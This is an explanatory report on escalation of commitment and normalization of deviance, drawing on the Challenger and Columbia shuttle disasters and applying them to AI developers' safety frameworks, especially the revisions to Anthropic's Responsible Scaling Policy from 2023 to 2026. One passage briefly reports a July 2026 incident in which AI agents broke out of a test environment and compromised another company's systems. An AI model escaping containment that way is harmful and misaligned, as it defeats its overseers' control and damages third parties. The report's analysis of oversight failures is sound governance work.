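Shoreham is one case, and researchers chose it because it went badly. Companies also finish projects that looked hopeless halfway through, and few people would call those escalation. Ross and Staw studied an organisation because nearly all earlier research was about individuals. They argue that the case supports a model in which escalation develops over time, and they use it to work out how such episodes end.

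### When continuing is the right decision

The main objection to this research is that persistence is often sensible. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to tell which division would earn more, so a student could rationally have backed either. In one of Armstrong's experiments, 61% of the students said they would have liked more information. A division with bad results might need more research money because its products are out of date, and research can take longer than five years to pay off.

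A series of reasonable decisions can also look like escalation in hindsight. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, presents a computer model in which a decision maker makes no decision errors but still invests beyond the point where benefits equal costs. In *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (1991), Bowen and Radzicki add that some costs arise only if a project stops and may be crucial to the decision. For instance, a builder that cancels a power plant may still have to pay its contractors and clear the site.

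Schultze and colleagues accept that experimenters usually can't say how much a person ought to invest, which is why they compare people who made the first choice with people who inherited it. Both groups have the same figures, so if one invests more, something other than the figures must explain the difference. This partly answers the objection by showing that responsibility affects the decision, but it doesn't show which group decided better, because the people who inherited the choice may have been too quick to give up.

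Stopping a project too early is also a mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguished persisting with a failing product from abandoning a promising one, and found that each mistake had a different effect on how the managers handled their next project. An AI developer could make either mistake. If it holds back a harmless model, it loses money and its customers lose a useful product.

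### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer might escalate its efforts to build and release models while weakening its safety commitment. A developer that has paid to train a model and then finds that the model exceeds a risk threshold can delay the release, pay for stronger safeguards, or conclude that the threshold or the test was wrong. The last option lets the project continue on schedule.

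Several conditions from the experiments are also present at AI developers. The executives who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate may also have approved the model's development. They have to interpret ambiguous test results, and much of the training cost may already be sunk. Deciding as a group may not help much, since *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* found that groups also escalate their commitment when they are responsible for an earlier investment.

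The bad news for Staw's students was that their division was losing money, but a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has often learned that the model is unusually good at something. The skills that took OpenAI's Astra to the Critical threshold, for example, would also be valuable to customers who defend computer systems. The developer stands to earn money from the release, while most of the potential harm would fall on other people. It might loosen its rules simply because doing so is profitable, without any need to justify a past decision. Martens and Orzen's result is another reason for some caution, since the different reaction they saw depended on a financial loss.

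Participants in the experiments described here decided how much to invest, but could not change the standard for what counted as failure. The closest evidence is that people who made the first choice judged expert reports more favourably. That is similar to judging a safety test too favourably, but less similar to rewriting a framework that a board must approve and outsiders can read.

Self-justification may not always favour a release. The people who wrote a threshold may feel as responsible for it as others feel for the model they trained. If they have defended the threshold in public, they might resist changing it even when the evidence shows it is wrong. Which attachment has more influence could depend on who makes the final decision, and some experiments on reducing escalation therefore give later decisions to someone who did not make the first one.

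The experiments provide the least evidence about long series of decisions, because most of those described here asked people to invest a second time and then ended. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which escalation appeared at first but faded as the bad news continued. If AI developers behave in the same way, attachment to a past decision might explain one or two generous revisions, but probably not a series lasting several years. A longer series would need a cause that outlasts individual decision makers, such as the gradual change in what NASA's engineers and managers regarded as an acceptable risk.

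## How do organisations come to accept risks they once ruled out?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as normal. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 despite years of damage to seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. A seal failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

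Vaughan argued that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe, because their organisation had kept giving them information that supported the belief (summarised in Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*). She rejected the explanation that managers knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule.

### The O-ring record

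The contractor Morton Thiokol built the motors of the shuttle's two boosters in segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. At each joint, putty and two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup for the first. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), reports that neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

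In a 1977 test, before the shuttle had flown, the metal parts of a joint bent away from each other under pressure. Thiokol had expected them to close up. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but Thiokol thought the movement would cause no significant problems, and the design stayed. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had moved, and reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the rule a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

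The Presidential Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* follows the damage through the reviews that NASA held before each launch.

| Flight | Deepest erosion of a first O-ring (inches) | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | 0.040 | "Acceptable" |
| 11th, April 1984 | 0.034 | Described at a lower-level review, left out of the final one |
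| 12th, August 1984 | 0.046, with the first soot behind a ring | "Allowable" |
| 15th, January 1985 | 0.038, with hot gas past the first ring in four joints | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16th, April 1985 | 0.068 | No mention found |
| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171, with 0.032 on the second ring | "Closed" after a change to a leak test |
| 18th, June 1985 | 0.023 | No mention found |
| 20th, August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
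| 22nd, October 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23rd, November 1985 | 0.039 | Final review reported no anomalies |
| 24th, January 1986 | 0.011 | Final review, three days after launch, reported no anomalies |

Reviewers came to compare the damage with a different standard, though the damage itself did not get steadily worse. The second flight had the deepest erosion seen before the accident in the joints between segments, the type of joint that failed on Challenger.

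At first, the standard for the space shuttle's boosters was that their O-rings should not erode at all. In March 1984, a calculation of how much erosion the rings could withstand replaced that standard. Thiokol estimated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held in a laboratory test at three times the motor's pressure, which left a margin of less than 6%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He had used a different test, in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing, and compared that figure with the worst erosion seen in a joint between segments, 0.053 inches, instead of the 0.090 inches Thiokol had predicted.

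On the 17th flight, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, although the latest version of the model had put the maximum at 0.070. The ring had never sealed, which the model did not allow for, and only the second ring had held the gas back. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, which meant that NASA had to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and again for Challenger.

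Marshall blamed the failure on a leak test, because at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. It raised the pressure to 200. But the test blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it to get a more reliable test.

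By the autumn of 1985, reviewers were comparing new erosion with old. The 0.075 inches found after the 22nd flight was deeper than anything seen before 1985, but it looked ordinary next to the 0.171 inches found earlier that year. This is another example of the moving baseline, and here a bad result made later ones easier to accept. This can happen even when nobody is defending their own past decision, as people were in the experiments on escalation of commitment. Mulloy took over the boosters a year after the first erosion, and inherited a record of shuttles that had flown with it and come back.

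Vaughan calls another part of the problem structural secrecy. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes it as a lack of communication between the layers of NASA's administration. It can happen without anyone hiding information. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, an 18-page analysis for managers at Marshall noted that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past an O-ring. By the final review at headquarters, one chart had replaced the 18 pages, and it did not mention temperature. According to the Presidential Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the people who decided to launch Challenger didn't know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch.

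Engineers had advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F, and the joints between its booster segments were at about 31°F. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no link between temperature and damage. The link appears only when the undamaged flights are included. Hot gas had damaged O-rings in the joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above.

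### Feynman on margins and odds

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, attacked NASA's use of safety margins in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 went only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The rings were not supposed to erode either, so the erosion meant that engineers did not understand the joint and couldn't know that the next case would be less than three times as deep.

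He found the erosion model just as weak. It was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points lay at twice the value on the curve. That scatter alone made erosion at twice the predicted depth plausible. Doubling Thiokol's maximum of 0.090 inches gives 0.180, nearly twice the 0.095 that the ring had survived in the laboratory.

Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman thought the engineers were nearer the truth. Of almost 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, and he judged that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable even with special care. Marshall's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines, while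 their managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

The 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster could not settle the argument over how risky a launch was. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. Even at 1 in 25, the chance was 38%. The damaged O-rings provided much more information about the risk than the safe landings did.

Feynman also found that NASA had loosened, in stages, the rule it used to certify the engines' turbine blades. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the operating time NASA wanted to certify. NASA then began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines. When cracks turned up in the blades, it limited their use to 1,375 seconds. Inspectors had found the earliest cracks at that running time, so the limit no longer included the factor of two. Finally, a blade counted as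 a failure only if it broke, rather than cracked, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The last change might have been safe, because if cracks grow slowly, inspectors can catch them between flights. The US aviation regulator was considering an allowance for such cracks, but only for thoroughly tested materials and after careful analysis with known models. Feynman said the shuttle's engine met neither condition.

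### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that the original requirements barred the tank from shedding debris. Yet on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance.

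NASA gradually came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, since ground crews could replace damaged tiles between flights. It described new strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the tank and damaged a booster. NASA had required every earlier loss it noticed from that part of the tank to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers asked only for a study and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which ended in the loss of Columbia.

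At the review before the first of the two flights, managers heard that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but its calculation left out three known losses. The board counted seven losses, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, a rate of about 10%.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers in both accidents reversed the burden of proof at the last moment. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but those who raised concerns had to show that it was unsafe. Columbia's engineers wanted military images of the wing to find out how badly the foam had damaged it. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, which was hard to do without knowing the extent of the damage.

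The Columbia accident is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it first appears. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated it and wrote most of the chapter comparing it with Challenger, so the claim that foam and O-rings followed "identical trajectories" comes from the person who proposed the theory. The same chapter also notes that engineers wrote increasingly worried memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but the board found nothing similar about foam.

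### How success erodes a margin

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken gave an earlier account of Challenger in *Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). Engineers build in safety margins because they don't know exactly how much is enough. After a run of successes, managers conclude that part of the margin is waste and trim it to save time or money. If nothing goes wrong, they have a reason to trim again. Starbuck and Milliken argue that this fine-tuning continues until there is a serious failure. Much of it may be sensible, because unused margins cost money, but an organisation can't tell from its successes when to stop.

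The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work inside three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way. But people notice costs and workload every day, and may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

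Backup systems make that boundary even harder to see, because when one defence fails and the next one holds, the work carries on as usual. On the 17th shuttle flight, the second O-ring held and the crew landed safely. NASA discovered the first ring's failure only because it recovered the boosters from the sea and took them apart. Rasmussen's model explains the direction in which an organisation moves, but it can't predict how fast it will move or whether safety efforts will stop it.

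In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to lucky escapes. In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well placed relative to the sun. In the third, the same flaw made the mission fail. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure, though the manager's decisions were the same in all three.

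Another experiment put participants in charge of a simulated Mars rover. A severe storm was 95% likely, and driving through one had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so choosing to drive meant a 38% chance of ending the mission. Half of the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Their choice was partly reasonable. If the 40% figure were correct, a rover would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time, so several escapes are some reason to doubt it. But the researchers had stated the odds, and concluded that the earlier escapes had made the same odds feel less dangerous. The experiments involved single decisions about imaginary missions. They support one step in the theory, that people read a near miss as a success, but provide little evidence about whether a whole organisation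 would keep doing so for years.

### Applying the theory to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind earlier disasters are at work in AI development. Besides Challenger, their cases are the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. They base some of their claims about AI on documented events and infer others from the older cases.

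| Mechanism | What they document about AI | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Companies and governments compete to lead in AI | People who urge caution now carry the burden of proof |
| False assurance from past success | Models pass standard tests and still behave in worrying ways | Each release without a catastrophe lowers the bar for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that their companies put products first | Warnings don't reach the people who decide |
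| Weakened oversight | Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks | Standards can drift even if everyone acts in good faith |

The claim about the burden of proof has the least support. Three of the four works cited for it discuss AI races in general and date from 2014 to 2018, before any developer had a safety framework. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 also count against the claim.

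The resignations are evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but they don't show that management never heard the objections. A researcher who resigns over a decision may have argued against it to management and lost. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows a failure of containment, but it isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI came to regard such failures as normal.

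The point about oversight is the best supported, because nobody disputes that developers run their own frameworks. Boeing's employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and when the regulator's engineers objected, their managers overruled them. The comparison is imperfect. Oversight of Boeing weakened as the regulator handed over part of its job, whereas oversight of most AI developers was weak from the start because they began with no regulator.

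Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits, writing that "consistency is not proof". One would expect resignations and revised frameworks from companies that are drifting, but also from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. The researchers suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

### How strong is the theory?

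Researchers know the most about organisations that had disasters, because disasters lead to investigations. Barkett and colleagues say they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies, which found normalization in all five industries it covered. But the review was of studies that had applied the concept, so it can't show how common normalization is elsewhere.

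Measuring the danger of accepting anomalies would require counting the organisations that accepted similar ones and came to no harm. NASA itself did so many times. Its engineers expected numerous anomalies on every mission, and most turned out not to matter. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents and shed foam on most of them. Predicting a disaster from each accepted anomaly would have been wrong nearly every time. Aviation regulators have also relaxed some limits without a rise in accidents.

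NASA's engineers saw O-ring erosion one case at a time, among many other faults and with undamaged flights in between, so the trend was less obvious to them than it is in hindsight, when the cases are listed in date order. Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the Columbia board objected that a player knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff thought each launch was safe. The board also pointed out that NASA sometimes stopped flying for months to repair other faults, such as bad wiring, when it was clear they could lead to the loss of a shuttle.

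Still, some people saw the danger. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and "loss of human life". The commission concluded that a briefing at NASA headquarters that August was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Most large projects have worried engineers, so a warning alone doesn't prove that an organisation is drifting. A better sign in the O-ring case was that NASA kept accepting more damage even though it couldn't explain why the damage varied from flight to flight.

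### Where AI differs from the shuttle

NASA flew nearly the same booster joint 24 times before the Challenger accident, and after almost every flight it could measure the O-rings to a thousandth of an inch. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, and each is a new system. Millions of users will soon expose a model's common faults, but there may be no sign of a rare catastrophic misuse until it happens. A safe release is therefore even weaker evidence about the next model than a safe landing was about the next flight. Barkett and colleagues add that AI failures are harder to measure than O-ring erosion, and that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal for the system.

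It is also harder to define deviance for AI developers than it was for NASA. The rule against O-ring erosion was based on how the joint was meant to work, and NASA broke the rule without changing it. A capability threshold is a forecast of which abilities will prove dangerous, made before anyone has operated a model that has them. Some thresholds are bound to be wrong, so an honest correction is more likely than it was for the O-rings. But a developer that wants to go past its threshold can also rewrite it, and exceeding the old threshold then no longer counts as a deviation.

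AI developers know more about this kind of failure than NASA did in 1986. Many employ large safety teams, and some publish warnings about their own technology. That knowledge may not be enough, since NASA already knew what had caused the Challenger accident when it lost Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, but that management later undid them under pressure to cut costs.

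Developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can look for drift before an accident, whereas most of the arguments for flying the space shuttle Challenger with damaged O-rings became public only after seven people had died.

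## How has Anthropic changed its framework since 2023?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, so it has the longest record of revisions. It issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and may have amended the policy again since.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind; tests at least every three months |
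| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | General standards replace prescribed tests and safeguards; tests at least every six months |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; duty to delay depends on competitors; Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap |
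| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases; AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons reworded |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again; fewer employees see unredacted Risk Reports |

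### The promise to pause

Version 1.0 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

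Under the first version of the policy, if a model in training triggered a test for the next level, training could continue if the security measures for that level were ready. If they weren't, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. Anthropic could therefore re-estimate a model's risk after a bad result, but only if the board approved the amendment.

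Version 2.0 replaced this procedure with a more flexible one. If a model needed level 3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving the model to an isolated network. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete it, though it expected this to be rare. It still promised to pause training any model at least as capable as the one in question until the level 3 security standard was in place.

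This was a smaller retreat than the wording suggests, because the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards. But two executives now judged whether the measures met that standard, and they only had to share their plan with the board.

Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make the case that a model was well below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025 when it applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

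Version 3.0 ended the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

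| Competitors' position | Must Anthropic delay a highly capable model that lacks adequate protections? |
|---|---|
| None is close | Yes, while Anthropic's lead lasts |
| Some are close, and all of those have strong protections | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| Some are close, and at least one has weak protections | No |
| Unclear | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

The third row describes the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The company said this situation had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The fourth row may matter just as much, since developers know little about each other's unreleased models. Both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic may have no duty to delay when that evidence is missing.

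The standard for acceptable risk also changed. Up to version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models below acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, it has promised to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. For example, version 2.2 required any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress to have, at minimum, security that would protect it from theft by states. Version 3.0 made security of roughly that standard a recommendation for the whole industry, while Anthropic's own plan was to complete ambitious research projects on how to stop the best-equipped attackers.

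In April 2026, version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the two commitments don't cover. The company called this a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing.

### Smaller changes to testing

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases partway through a training run. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.

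In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 of its framework, published the same day, extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter schedule had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and that the extra three days had produced better results. This is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, but a three-day delay is poor evidence that the interval needed to double.

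Anthropic's own figures suggest that the change could let models exceed the original safety margin between tests. In a later version of the framework, Anthropic informally estimated that techniques applied after training, such as better prompting and tools, were improving models as much as a threefold increase in computing power each year. That is equivalent to an increase of about 1.32 times in three months and 1.73 times in six. Under the original three-month schedule, a model could be almost 4 × 1.32 = 5.3 times ahead of the last one tested before another test was due, which was within the sixfold margin. Under the new six-month schedule, it could be almost 4 × 1.73 = 6.9 times ahead, which would have exceeded the margin if version 2.0 had not also dropped it.

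Version 3.0 then removed the fourfold trigger. Anthropic must instead publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. These rules depend more on Anthropic's judgement, and none requires it to stop and test at a set point during training. Anthropic had described effective compute as a fairly new concept that it might replace, which could explain why it removed the trigger, but it did not mention the removal in its announcement of version 3.0.

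The late tests were one of four shortfalls that Anthropic reported from its first year under the policy. In another, staff had replaced the policy's placeholder tests for autonomous AI without amending the policy, although it could be read as requiring one. Version 2.0 resolved this ambiguity by no longer prescribing tests. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, but Version 2.0 also removed the board's control over what happened after a failed test.

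In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed or clarified the rule. In the fourth, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic began tracking the gaps. Changing a rule after failing to meet it could be a sign of either drift or learning, but Anthropic disclosed these cases voluntarily.

Anthropic also downgraded a threshold in version 2.0. Originally, a model needed level 3 safeguards if it could complete half of a set of tasks that might help it survive on its own, such as writing a program that spreads across poorly protected computers. Under version 2.0, reaching a similar level of ability led only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities did not require level 3 safeguards at the original threshold, but it gave no test results in the changelog to support this.

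### Who the security standard covers

In version 1.0 of its framework, Anthropic promised that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to be able to steal a level 3 model, and that states could do so only at significant expense. By version 2.2, the standard no longer covered state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted the company.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the protection against insiders. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote excluded every insider who had continuing access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model). The standard still covered employees without such access, who are the least able to steal a model.

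Anthropic argued that the level 3 security standard didn't need to protect against the few employees capable of stealing a model, because it thought they made little difference to the overall risk. It was concerned about large numbers of users getting help with weapons from an unprotected model, and it thought these users were more likely to find a way around the safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy.

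The new footnote took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic first applied the standard. The timing fits two explanations. The company may have been unable to meet the old requirement in time, or its staff may have first examined the requirement closely when they had to implement it, and found that it didn't match the threat. Anthropic published its reasons and a marked-up copy showing every edit, so outsiders could at least see the change.

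Later versions addressed the threat from insiders again, but mostly by setting goals. Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect the most capable models even from malicious employees with full access, including a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive records of AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour.

### Safeguards that Anthropic never defined

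In 2023, Anthropic put off defining safeguards for level 4 and above because it could not predict what such models would need. It promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 2.1 of the framework, less than two months before it first used level 3 safeguards. It said dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. Instead, it promised to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

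The same version added a second biological threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. But Anthropic still hadn't set out the level 4 safeguards in detail when it abandoned fixed levels for future models in version 3.0. The company therefore never had to show that it could meet the strictest requirements in its original plan.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development. The developer that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research, so the world could end up less safe.

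Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement, based on two and a half years of experience. First, its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

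The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had prioritised competitiveness and growth. The last reason was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

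Anthropic also considered keeping its promise to pause but defining the missing level 4 and level 5 safeguards so that it could easily meet them. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found this much harder to notice than a public rewrite, and it would have looked more like drift.

Anthropic had learned that a promise to pause would reduce the overall risk less than it had hoped, and might require more sacrifice to keep. None of these reasons shows that the risks were smaller than the company had believed in 2023, and the biology results had left it less able to rule out danger. A trial showing that a threshold was set too low would be a different kind of evidence. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether what Anthropic learned justified the change.

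No reckless competitor had yet forced the choice, so Anthropic could have kept its promise until one did. It chose to change the policy before its models reached the higher levels. This avoided a decision under pressure, but it also meant giving up the commitment because of a forecast.

### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. But he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself.

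Critics who call version 3.0 a broken promise can point to Anthropic's own words. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of Anthropic's framework. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also reads the first version as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. People may have relied on that commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many employees joined because the company was known for responsible practices.

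The earlier versions only partly support Karnofsky. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it would revise the policy but expected most updates to be incremental. It foresaw loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, and only after consulting governments. A footnote excluded other companies' models from the baseline for measuring risk. Anthropic wrote that the danger from those models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

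By version 2.2, a different footnote gave Anthropic much more freedom. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total risk. The company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Karnofsky's description fits this footnote well but fits the 2023 text poorly.

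A reader in 2023 could have known that the policy might change, but had little reason to expect Anthropic to make its central commitment depend on competitors. Whether this broke a promise depends on how much weight one gives to the company's right to amend its own policy. The word "commit" suggests that the right had limits. But Anthropic changed the rule openly and in advance, which is more honest than leaving the promise in place and ignoring it later.

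### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 introduced two regular publications. One is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic has to describe what its models can do, how they could cause harm and how well its safeguards work, and assess the overall risk. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the total because of competitors' models. It must also report notable changes to its safeguards since the previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the policy itself. Readers can use these reports to follow changes that would be hard to spot by comparing versions of the policy.

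Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public copy leaves out important parts. Experts with no financial interest in the company read a nearly complete copy and publish their comments. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trials.

Anthropic also promised in version 3.0 to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Less than five months later, it cut this to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted copies for the rest. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer employees can now check whether the company has left out something important.

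The second publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. The company keeps an archive of old goals, so outsiders can check whether it has weakened any.

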